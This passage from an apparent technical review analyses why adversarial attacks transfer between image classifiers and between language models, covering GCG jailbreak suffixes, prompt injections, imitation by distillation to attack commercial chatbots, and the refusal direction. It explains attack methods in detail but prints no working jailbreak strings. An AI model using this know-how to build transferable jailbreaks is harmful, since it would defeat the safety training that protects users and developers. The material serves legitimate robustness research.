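Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 classifiers to sort news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. Their attacks replaced words with dictionary synonyms of the same part of speech. For each source model, they picked 500 altered texts that had already fooled it and tried them on the other classifiers, so the success rate on the source model is always 100 per cent.

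One attack, which greedily replaces the most influential words, had an average transfer rate of 35.4 per cent on news articles, compared with 19.6 per cent for the plain iterated image attack. Texts built on LSTM networks worked 44.8 per cent of the time on other LSTMs, but only 19.0 per cent of the time on BERT and its relatives. Texts built on the BERT family worked on LSTMs 35.7 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues noticed that attention in the BERT models was spread over more of the words, which would make the models harder to fool by changing a few.

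They also measured how often attacks transfer between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting points, and used that rate as a baseline for how much each difference between models reduces transfer. Changing how the classifier splits text (into characters, word fragments or whole words) lowered the rate by 28.6 percentage points, changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7, and changing the number of layers lowered it by 6.6. With a second attack, based on a genetic algorithm, the order was the same but no change lowered the rate by more than about 3 points on news articles, so the size of these effects depends heavily on the attack.

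As with images, better attack methods transfer much better. Yuan and colleagues used six classifiers together to derive general rules for replacing one word with another, then applied the rules without querying the target. They fooled the classifier on 69.0 per cent of news articles across all 63 models, compared with 69.1 per cent for the greedy attack when it could query each target directly. Those 63 included the source models, but the method also matched a direct attack fairly closely on three classifiers not used to derive the rules, in a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It succeeded 68.4 to 73.8 per cent of the time, while the direct attack succeeded 67.7 to 75.8 per cent of the time and needed about 24 queries per text.

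The rules may work so widely because the classifiers learned from the same data. Ranking replacements by how strongly each word was associated with a label in the training texts, without using any model, still produced success rates of 39.6 per cent on news and 79.0 per cent on film reviews. Yuan and colleagues also don't mention removing texts that the target had already misclassified, so some of the 79.0 per cent may be errors that had nothing to do with the replaced words.

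### Success on the target relative to the source

Some attacks barely work even on the source model, the one they were built on. Dividing the success rate on the target model by the rate on the source model corrects for this difference too. Xu and colleagues call the result the transfer ratio. A value of 1 means the attack works equally well on both models.

The ratio of transfer success to direct success can mislead when the source model is hard to attack. Xu and colleagues report an average ratio of 2.62 for DrAttack, which splits a request into harmless-looking parts, although its prompts worked on only 11.4 per cent of requests to the target models. They attribute ratios above 1 to a well-protected source and a weaker target, but averaging the ratios makes the effect look larger. DrAttack succeeded directly on just 2.5 per cent of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four source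 models, and dividing by such a small number gives a very large ratio. If we average the direct success rates on the four sources before dividing, DrAttack's ratio is 0.44, and the highest ratio among the 13 methods is 0.74.

The ratio of target to source success rates also differs from the share of successful attacks that transfer. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts work on the source and 20 work on the target, which gives a ratio of 0.4. If only 10 of those 20 also worked on the source, a fifth of the successful prompts transferred. The two measures agree when every prompt works on the source, as in the experiment with text classifiers, and nearly agree for image attacks that almost always succeed on the source.

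The table restates some of the published results as ratios, without correcting for failures that need no attack. Success rates are in per cent.

| Attack | Results from | Source | Target | Ratio | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated image attack, any wrong label | Wang and colleagues | 99.6 | 19.6 | 0.20 | Ordinary errors may be a large part of the target rate |
| OPS, any wrong label | Wang and colleagues | 99.8 | 96.5 | 0.97 | Easiest goal, undefended targets |
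| OPS, chosen label | Wang and colleagues | 84.4 | 23.7 | 0.28 | 300 rounds instead of ten |
| L2T, chosen label | Wang and colleagues | 100.0 | 77.6 | 0.78 | 300 rounds, undefended targets |
| L2T, chosen label, adversarially trained target | Wang and colleagues | 100.0 | 0.2 | 0.002 | A single defended target |
| Synonym swaps between text classifiers | Yuan and colleagues | 100.0 | 35.4 | 0.35 | Only texts that fooled the source |
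| GCG suffixes between open chatbots | Eddoubi and colleagues | 56 | 15 | 0.27 | Two weak targets supply most successes |
| GCG injections, Qwen3-4B to GPT-5 | Hofer and colleagues | 61.3 | below 2 | below 0.04 | Specific action, well-defended target |
| Thirteen jailbreak methods, average | Xu and colleagues | 45.8 | 22.1 | 0.48 | Small targets, no rate for bare requests |
| Readable injections first successful on Claude Opus 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | 50 or more | 44–81 | at most 0.9–1.6 | Easier targets, on which attackers may have practised |

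The ratios vary more within each medium than between the two. Much of the gap between 96.5 per cent and below 2 per cent comes from the attack's goal and the target's defences, since a targeted image attack on an adversarially trained classifier fails about as completely as an optimised string does on GPT-5. But image attacks still transfer better than optimised suffixes when the targets are weaker. Even when L2T must produce one chosen label out of a thousand, it keeps 78 per cent of its success on undefended classifiers, compared with about 27 per cent for GCG suffixes between open chatbots.

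## Whether discrete text limits transfer

The discreteness of text explains at most part of why optimised suffixes transfer less well than image perturbations. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but has to replace a token entirely, which makes working suffixes harder to find and rules out some of the methods that help image attacks transfer. But researchers have also raised transfer rates a great deal while still searching over tokens.

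### The size of the search

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With the usual budget of 16, the attacker can leave each value alone or move it by up to 16 steps either way, which gives 33 options per value. That makes 33^150,528 possible images, or about 10^228,600, ignoring the fact that values near 0 or 255 have fewer options. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 32,000^20 strings, or about 10^90.

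An attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the possible text strings or image changes. Xiao and colleagues tested 128 candidate strings in each of the 500 rounds of an ordinary GCG search, or 64,000 strings in all. The total number of options therefore matters less than how many of them work and how easily a search can find them.

Evidence is mixed on whether longer suffixes transfer better, as they should if transfer suffered because there are too few strings to choose from. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, Llama-2. Yet suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini, although five tokens allow only about 3 × 10^22 strings and 60 allow about 10^270. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 tokens worked better than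 50 or 20, but does not specify whether this was on the source model or on others.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes a search that narrows the choice further, to the few tokens the model predicts are most likely to come next. The resulting suffixes worked unchanged on models of the same family with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Unrestricted searches often pick rare tokens, such as control characters, and the paper links rare tokens to poor transfer.

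### Gradients for pixels and for tokens

To shortlist token swaps, GCG estimates how much each one would lower the loss:

predicted fall in loss = −∇L · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new represent the old and new tokens as lists as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is calculated as if these entries could vary smoothly, so that an attacker could replace one per cent of a token. It gives the slope of the loss at the old token, and the formula holds that slope constant all the way to the new one.

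Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way from one token to another changes the loss by −2t + 3t². The gradient at the starting token captures only the first term. It predicts a fall of 0.2 for moving a tenth of the way, close to the true fall of 0.17. It predicts a fall of 2 for the whole swap, but the loss rises by 1. An attacker working on an image can take the small step and then measure the gradient again, while one working on text has to make the whole swap.

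Image gradients are also unreliable over longer distances. This helps explain why the iterated attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which moves each pixel value by only 1.6 per step, fools its source model about twice as often as the one-step attack.

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) likens the search over discrete tokens to transferring an attack between image models. In both cases, the attacker follows an inexact gradient. The image attacker uses the source model's gradient instead of the target's, and the text attacker uses the gradient of an imaginary continuous token, which differs from the effect of a real token swap. The paper therefore uses techniques from image transfer attacks to improve the token search.

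However, the poor gradient may not matter much, because GCG uses it only to make a shortlist of candidate tokens. Hofer and colleagues replaced those candidates with random tokens and kept the rest of the search the same. On Qwen3-4B, in two of their four simulated settings, the random version succeeded about 33 per cent of the time and the ordinary one about 25 per cent. Nurlanov and colleagues got a similar result for jailbreaks of Llama-2. When both methods tested the same number of strings, random proposals succeeded 42 per cent of the time and GCG 45 per cent.

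The search is still necessary. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reports that random suffixes were much less effective than optimised ones.

All these tests measure success on the source model. A misleading gradient can explain why a search finds few working strings, but not why a string that works on one model fails on another.

### Strings that other models split differently

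Developers build their own tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. One might split "seashells" into "sea" and "shells", and another into "seash" and "ells". This hardly matters for ordinary words, because each model has learned their meaning from its own tokens. But a nonsensical suffix may depend on particular tokens, and may not transfer if the target model's tokeniser splits the text differently.

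The same problem can arise on the source model. A search might place the tokens "car" and "pet" next to each other. Written out as text, they become "carpet", which the tokeniser may encode as a single token, so the model receives a different sequence from the one the search tested. Hofer and colleagues rejected any swap that produced a different token sequence when converted to text and back. They also allowed only printable ASCII characters, so that the strings would pass intact through the data formats that agents use.

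Tokeniser mismatch could explain why the adversarial strings transferred to other Qwen3 models, which share a tokeniser, but not to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other similarities within the Qwen3 family could also explain this.

*AnchorRep* tested suffixes from other models on Mistral-7B. Those from the six models derived from Mistral, which share its tokeniser, worked on an average of 36 per cent of requests, and those from the 13 unrelated models worked on 34 per cent. Suffixes from Qwen-1.5-7B worked on 47 per cent, more than those from any model derived from Mistral. Mistral is an easy target and might have answered some of these requests without any suffix, but a different tokeniser evidently didn't stop the suffixes from working. A shared tokeniser isn't enough for transfer either. Vicuna uses the same tokeniser as Llama-2, yet no suffix from Vicuna worked on Llama-2 in the tests by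 Eddoubi and colleagues.

Tokenisers also limit which source models an attacker can combine. GCG calculates one gradient entry for each token in the vocabulary, so an attacker can't simply add the entries from models with different vocabularies. Gradient attacks on several models therefore usually need models with the same tokeniser, such as Vicuna and Guanaco, which are both based on Llama.

Nurlanov and colleagues avoid this restriction by not using gradients. They run each candidate string through every source model's own tokeniser and add up the losses. Adding models with other tokenisers raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2 to 22.0 per cent. They attribute the gain mainly to the mix of tokenisers, but it might have come from using more models. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, in which case the number of successes would have risen from five to nine.

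### How image attacks avoid overfitting

Image researchers have several ways to reduce overfitting to the source model, and one of the oldest is momentum. At each step, the attacker combines the new gradient with a running total of the earlier ones:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries stops a step with a large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how quickly older gradients fade, and μ = 0 gives the plain iterated attack.

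For example, the scaled gradient at one pixel might be 3, −2, 3 and −2 in successive steps, in some small unit. The plain attack alternately brightens and darkens the pixel, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the attack brightens the pixel at every step. A direction that persists over many steps is more likely to affect other classifiers than one that keeps reversing.

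Another approach is to calculate the gradient on randomly altered copies of the picture, such as resized or shifted ones. Different classifiers rely on different parts of a picture, so a perturbation that still works after these changes is less likely to depend on how one classifier processes the picture.

Attackers can also look for flat maxima. A method called RAP chooses the image x′ whose loss stays highest under the worst small extra change n:

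maximise over x′ the minimum over n of L(f(x′ + n), y).

The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with the target's landscape a slightly shifted copy of the source's. An image on a narrow peak in the source's landscape may land on low ground in the target's, while an image in the middle of a high plateau will probably stay on it.

Using several source models has a similar purpose, because the attacker gains little from a detail that affects only one of them. For example, the altered pictures that Yuan, Mao and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4 worked far more often when made with three source encoders than with one.

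In the benchmark, adding random resizing and padding to momentum raises the average on the seven unseen undefended classifiers from 34.3 to 50.9 per cent, and shuffling and rotating blocks of the picture raises it to 84.5 per cent. RAP averages 58.4 per cent, well below MEF, a newer method that also seeks flat maxima.

### Counterparts for text

Some of these methods can be applied to tokens. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) adds momentum to GCG's gradients. But GCG uses those gradients only to pick candidate token swaps, and picking candidates at random works about as well, so momentum probably helps less here than it does for images.

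Random transformations have no exact counterpart in text, since an attacker can't resize a suffix or shift it by a few pixels. The nearest equivalent is probably optimising one suffix on many requests, which makes it work in different contexts. Flat maxima are also difficult to find, because even the closest neighbours of a string differ from it by a whole token, and the loss can change sharply between them.

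Text attackers can, however, test many candidate strings on the source model instead of simply choosing the one with the lowest loss. Nurlanov and colleagues kept every string their search tested. They picked the 50 with the lowest loss and 50 more from different rounds of the search, then checked which produced harmful replies from the source model. Strings with the lowest loss tended to be near-copies of one another, and the mixed selection raised success in this check from about 78 to 86 per cent. Strings that passed the check succeeded on 82.9 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 51.2 per cent of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with up to 20 strings per request.

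Xiao and colleagues' broader search provides better evidence that the choice of string matters for transfer. It raised the average transfer rate by about 17 percentage points over ordinary GCG, but by less than 5 points when they chose the final string only by its average loss. Most of the improvement therefore came not from changing the kind of tokens but from choosing better among strings the search had already found, by also considering how many requests each string worked on and how it did on the hardest ones.

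### Suffixes with a high loss

*AnchorRep* tested suffixes from five source models on 29 new requests to Mistral-7B. Suffixes with a high loss (1.5 or more) transferred to these requests more often than those with a low loss (71.3 against 46.3 per cent), which looks like overfitting. The most successful suffix had a loss of 2.04 and worked on 93.1 per cent of the requests.

But this comparison measures transfer across prompts. Every suffix faced the same target model, so the comparison can't show whether poorly optimised suffixes work on a wider range of models. The high-loss suffixes may also have come from models that are hard to attack, as the suffixes that transferred best did in Eddoubi and colleagues' tests.

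Another test in the same appendix varied the length of the search directly, and its result points slightly the other way. Suffixes from a ten-round search on Mistral worked on 30.0 per cent of other requests, and those from a 500-round search worked on 36.2 per cent. The longer search helped only slightly, even though it cut the average loss from 2.94 to 1.06.

Even this kind of transfer depends heavily on the model. Suffixes carried over to new requests less than 1 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and 5.3 per cent on Qwen-1.5-14B. Zou and colleagues observed that transfer to other models rose and then fell during a search. This finding is more relevant to whether attacks overfit to a source model, though it comes from a single set-up.

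### The prescribed opening of the reply

Yang and colleagues argue instead that suffixes overfit mainly because GCG's loss prescribes the opening words of the reply. Many strings might make a model comply, but GCG favours those that also make the source model begin with the prescribed words, and models differ in how they would naturally begin. When Yang and colleagues asked for numbered steps, Llama-3 and Gemma preferred a bold heading after a blank line, while Llama-2 preferred a plain heading on the next line. Forcing Llama-3 out of its usual format does not help a suffix work against another model.

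Their measurements on Llama-3 fit this account. The loss over the first ten tokens of the model's own replies to harmless requests was between 0.04 and 0.24. GCG's loss on the prescribed opening stayed well above that range even after the suffix had begun to work. When the suffix worked on other models, they often produced harmful answers without the prescribed opening.

Yang and colleagues then changed the attack by adding a readable instruction telling the model how to begin and by counting only the first few tokens of the opening in the loss. They also put the optimised string before the request instead of after it. The string was still a sequence of tokens that GCG found in 500 rounds. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, on seven target models.

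| Source model | Ordinary loss | Only first tokens counted | Only instruction added | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18.4 | 14.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.5 | 18.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

The improvement is large, but nearly all of it comes from the instruction, which the target models also receive. The instruction may work partly as a plain-language attack, and the comparison doesn't include the instruction without an optimised string. On GPT-4, the full method succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time with Llama-3 as the source. Zou and colleagues had reached 13.1 per cent on an earlier GPT-4 with a similar instruction and no suffix.

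Xiao and colleagues' results also suggest that the instruction accounts for much of the improvement in transfer, because their prompts included one even for ordinary GCG. Five target models appear in both papers. With Llama-2 as the source, Yang and colleagues' method raised the average on these five from 27 to 65 per cent in their own tests, but only from 49 to 60 per cent in Xiao and colleagues' tests. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, such as the length of the optimised string.

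A cleaner test keeps the instruction and changes only how much of the opening counts in the loss. With Llama-3 as the source, counting two tokens gave a success rate of 21 per cent on Llama-2. Counting the whole opening cut this to 2.5 per cent, while success on the source fell only from 85.2 to 71.8 per cent, so the prescribed text clearly did cause overfitting here. On Qwen2, a weaker target, the success rate was about 87 per cent in both cases.

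Nurlanov and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Their loss is even stricter about the opening, with a large penalty as soon as the reply departs from the prescribed words, yet their strings transferred well to GPT-3.5. They also checked the source model's full replies and tried 20 strings per request, which may have made up for the stricter loss.

Discrete tokens can't fully explain why attacks fail to transfer, either. Soft prompts and the 2024 jailbreak images came from continuous searches and still failed to transfer. The best hand-written injections worked on every model in the 2026 competition, even though they consist of ordinary tokens. Discreteness mainly makes the search harder and gives the attacker fewer ways to correct overfitting.

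Some models also resist transferred suffixes even after Yang and colleagues' two changes to the attack. With Llama-2 as the source, the improved attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on Qwen2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but only 16.7 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and 5.2 per cent on Llama-3. The limited ways an attacker can change text can't explain that gap, because all these models received the same strings.

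## Whether different models share the same weaknesses

A perturbation computed from one image classifier can fool another that was trained separately and has different weights. The best explanation is that both learn many of the same patterns from their data, including fragile ones that predict the label well but that faint noise can reverse. Language models that represent ordinary text in similar ways also tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, but similarity explains less about transfer between them than between classifiers. For optimised suffixes, the target's general vulnerability to suffixes seems to matter more than how closely it resembles the source model.

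### Decision boundaries that lie close together

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels, and a decision boundary is where two regions meet. An untargeted attack moves an image out of the region with its correct label. If another classifier's boundary lies in nearly the same place, the image will probably cross that one too.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, plotted the decision boundaries of five ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and added varying amounts of two perturbations, one along VGG-16's gradient and one in a random direction at right angles to it. The five boundaries around the correct label lined up well, and they were closer to the photograph along VGG-16's gradient than along the random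 direction.

The slice also suggests why targeted attacks transfer badly. Far from the photograph, the models disagreed about the label, and each model used at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole slice. In tests on 100 photographs with fairly heavy perturbations, untargeted attacks built on one model fooled another 61 to 95 per cent of the time, but targeted attacks produced the chosen label on another model at most 4 per cent of the time. When Liu and colleagues built targeted attacks on four models at once, the rate on the fifth rose to between 11 and 46 per cent.

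Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between different networks' decision boundaries on handwritten digits. In the attack direction, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the digit, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. Their attacks moved each digit by 5 units, far enough to cross both.

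Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many different directions would work. The more directions fool each model, the more likely it is that some fool both. If the loss is roughly linear and an attack needs only a fraction α of the rise in loss that the gradient direction gives, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work. An attack that needs a fifth of the rise therefore has up to 25. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled the source model, of which 25 also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2.

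But pointing to similar boundaries comes close to describing transfer instead of explaining it. As *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out, an adversarial example transfers exactly when one of the target's boundaries separates it from the original image. Similar boundaries make this more likely, but they don't determine whether a particular example transfers, and we still need to know why separately trained models have similar boundaries.

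### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over. They treated the loss as linear near the original input, as in the fast gradient sign method, but limited the total length of the perturbation to ε instead of limiting each pixel separately. Let ĝ be the gradient of the source model's loss and g the gradient of the target's. The attacker moves a distance ε in the direction of ĝ, and the target's loss rises by

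Δ = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with direct access to the target would follow g itself and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the damage that survives transfer.

For example, let ĝ = (3, 4), g = (0, 10) and ε = 0.1. A direct attack raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 10 = 1. The cosine between the gradients is 40 / (5 × 10) = 0.8, so the transferred attack raises the loss by 0.8. This cosine corresponds to the transfer ratio in Gupta and colleagues' rotation argument, but both gradients here are taken with respect to the same pixels, so there is no reason to expect the angle between them to be random.

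The formula also contains ‖g‖, the size of the target's gradient, which doesn't depend on the source. A target whose loss changes steeply is easier to fool with attacks from any source. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the source model's loss would change if the model were trained on a different sample of the same data. If it would change a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training set.

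They tested the three factors on digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from linear models to neural networks. Attacks transferred better when the gradients were better aligned. Simpler models were usually better sources of attacks because their loss is more stable. They were also usually harder targets because their gradients are smaller. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists rival explanations of transfer, including the tendency of attacks from simpler models to work on more complex ones.

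For linear models, the gradient points along the weights, so two models with similar weights must share adversarial examples. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s, which learned similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had offered the same explanation for neural networks in 2014. Liu and colleagues found that this explanation didn't hold for their ImageNet models, whose gradients were almost at right angles to each other even though attacks transferred well between them.

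The two findings are compatible, because a small cosine can be enough for transfer when the direct attack is far stronger than it needs to be. In the earlier example of a colour photograph, a step of 4 on every pixel value added about 6 to the loss, so the usual budget of 16 would add about 24. If only a twentieth of that carried over, the target's loss would still rise by 1.2, which divides the probability of the correct label by about three. Measurements at the original image may also understate the agreement that matters for transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports that different models' gradients are more alike at the decision boundary than at the original image.

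### Fragile features learned from the same data

Models could agree in this way because the training data largely determine what they learn. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with an attack that uses no source model. They averaged the 3s and the 7s in their training data separately, took the difference between the two averages, and used it to shift each digit slightly towards the other class. A person can still read the digits, though some show a faint trace of the other number. The shift cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2 to 39 per cent, a fully connected network's from 99.3 to 43, and a convolutional network's from 99.9 to 76. A close parallel in text is that Wallace and colleagues could find their trigger words from word counts alone.

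Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that pictures contain patterns that predict the label even in new pictures but are so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier uses them because it is trained only to get labels right. Classifiers trained on similar pictures learn many of the same patterns.

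Their main experiment went as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on small pictures in ten classes.
2. They took each training picture, for instance a dog, and picked another label at random, such as "cat". They then perturbed the picture slightly until the classifier labelled it a cat.
3. They stored the perturbed picture under the label "cat". To a person, most of the resulting collection looks mislabelled.
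4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this collection alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

The new classifier did far better than the 10 per cent it would get by guessing. The visible content of the training pictures was unrelated to their labels, so the classifier must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on real pictures of cats and dogs. In a stricter version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible animal would give wrong answers in the test. The new classifier still scored well above chance. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the architectures that learned most from a ResNet-50's perturbations were the ones its attacks fooled most often.

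The main reply was Preetum Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one model but not others trained for the same task, then repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The new classifier learned nothing useful about normal pictures. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit accidents of a single model, and the feature explanation doesn't account for them. It still explains transfer fairly well, since the new classifier learned nothing useful from perturbations that didn't transfer.

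If shared features cause transfer, models that rely on different features shouldn't share adversarial examples, even if both are easy to fool. To build such a case, Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. More than 60 per cent of attacks transferred between them. They then gave two central pixels in every picture the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. Only the quadratic model can use this clue, because neither pixel is informative on its own. An attacker could still fool the linear model with an ordinary perturbation and the quadratic model by flipping the signs of the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model.

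### Language models that group ordinary text alike

Chatbots are trained on much of the same text, but each developer does its own refusal training. Angell and colleagues asked whether models that represent ordinary text similarly are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Their 10,329 jailbreak prompts combined 33 strategies with 313 harmful requests.

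To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. If G and G′ are the sets of all such pairs of neighbours in the two models, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, the similarity is 50/150, or one third. Unrelated lists would score about 0.005. Like CKA, the measure ignores rotations. Angell and colleagues chose harmless instructions so that it wouldn't simply pick up similarities in how the models refuse.

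The study measured transfer with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target had a higher average score on the source than one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that results on the source don't help predict results on the target, and 1 means that they rank the jailbreaks perfectly. AUROC differs from a transfer rate because it doesn't depend on how many jailbreaks work on the target. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked, AUROC could still be close to 1, provided those ten were among the strongest on the source. This makes it useful here, because a target's general weakness doesn't raise the score.

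Angell and colleagues compared 190 pairs of models (counted as 380 because each pair appears in both directions) and averaged the results from the two directions. The more similar two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similar representations seem to be enough for jailbreaks to transfer, but not necessary. Models with at least 14 billion parameters followed the trend most closely, but there were only six of these, and three were versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

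Some of the agreement may come from the models' abilities rather than shared flaws. Several of the strategies put the request into a code such as ROT13, and a model that can't decode the request can't comply with it. Two small models would then fail to comply with the same prompts for reasons that have little to do with safety.

In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues changed the similarity between models directly through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers. They trained a Qwen model on answers from a Llama model, a Llama on answers from a Qwen, and a larger Qwen on answers from a Gemma. The imitator was the attacker's source model, and the model it imitated was the target. The training data contained the target's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions but none to harmful ones. They also mixed in refusals that the source model had written itself,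 so that it would still refuse harmful requests after training.

The similarity between Gemma and Qwen rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target. New GCG suffixes built on the imitators also transferred better than suffixes built on the original source models. An attacker could build an imitator of a commercial chatbot in the same way, without sending it a suspicious question. Attackers did something similar to MetaMind's digit classifier when they trained a substitute on its labels.

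This is better evidence than a correlation, but imitation also changes how a model words its answers, so the gain may not come from the representations alone. Angell and colleagues note that transfer and similarity didn't rise together during training, and suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

### Suffixes that push a model away from refusal

Ball and colleagues looked for the weakness that suffixes exploit. They started from the refusal direction, which is a model's average activation over many harmful requests minus its average over harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had shown that removing this direction makes a model comply with harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

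Let v be the refusal direction, a the activations for a harmful request, and a′ the activations for the same request with a suffix. The suffix push is how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal:

push = a · v − a′ · v.

The orthogonal shift is the length of the part of the movement at right angles to v. In two dimensions, let v = (1, 0), a = (5, 1) and a′ = (2, 5). The push is 5 − 2 = 3 and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4.

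Ball and colleagues used the 10,000 GCG suffixes they had built on each of four models to estimate how these quantities affect the chance that a suffix works on a request it wasn't built for. They also included how strongly the request alone points along the refusal direction. The table gives the change in the log-odds of success when each quantity rises by one standard deviation. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

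| Suffixes built on → tried on | Request's alignment with refusal | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → itself | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna → itself | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 → itself | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 → itself | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 → Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) |

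For suffixes from Llama 3.2 tried on Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 3.8 (e^1.34). The push matters in every row with a significant result. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, and its sign differs between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly predicts whether a suffix built for one works on the other.

Only the last two rows concern transfer between models, and suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 too rarely for the last row to show a pattern. The evidence that push drives transfer from one model to another therefore comes from one pair of models, in one direction.

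Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate across requests from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, but a stronger reward lowered it to about 1 per cent. The push seems to have a small effect of its own, but this test did not involve a second model.

Similarity alone can't explain why suffixes transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen in one direction but not the other, because similarity is the same in both directions.

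### Similar models or easy targets

*AnchorRep* reports that, among pairs of models from the same family, suffixes tended to transfer more often between models with more similar representations, as measured by CKA (rank correlation +0.91). Among pairs from different families, suffixes tended to transfer less often between more similar models (−0.34). These results seem to contradict each other. *AnchorRep* treats the first as evidence that suffixes exploit a shared representation and uses it to motivate a defence.

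The paper's full results suggest a simpler explanation for both signs, which is that some models are easy to attack with any suffix. Suffixes from other models worked on 60 to 82 per cent of requests to NeuralChat, depending on the source model, but on no more than 1 per cent of requests to Llama-3. NeuralChat may answer some of these requests without a suffix, which would make it look even easier to attack.

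The same-family correlation rests on 26 pairs. Fifteen of these link Mistral with models derived from it, including NeuralChat and several other easy targets. Their transfer rates, averaged over both directions, are about 30 to 76 per cent. The other 11 pairs, mostly Llama models, have rates of 1 to 19 per cent. CKA is also higher for the Mistral pairs, at about 1.00, while for the Llama pairs it can be as low as 0.92. If every Mistral pair ranks above every other pair on both measures, the expected rank correlation is about 0.73 even when similarity and transfer are unrelated within each group. Much of the +0.91 correlation may therefore reflect one family of similar, weakly protected models.

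The correlation also depends on which models are included. The paper excluded Gemma and DeepSeek from the families because their representations didn't match, and counted Baichuan2 with the Llama models because its representations matched theirs. It also left out Hermes-2, a Mistral derivative that was a poor target but a good source. Including Hermes-2 lowers the correlation to +0.78.

Easy targets can also explain the negative correlation between similarity and transfer. The most similar pairs across families, Llama models with Qwen or Yi, score between 0.72 and 0.84 on a measure of how alike two models rank the distances between harmful prompts. All of these models are fairly hard to attack, and the transfer rate averages about 8 per cent. Mistral and its derivatives score only 0.08 to 0.14 with the same models, but the transfer rate for those pairs averages about 27 per cent because one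 of the two directions tests suffixes on the Mistral models, which are easy to attack.

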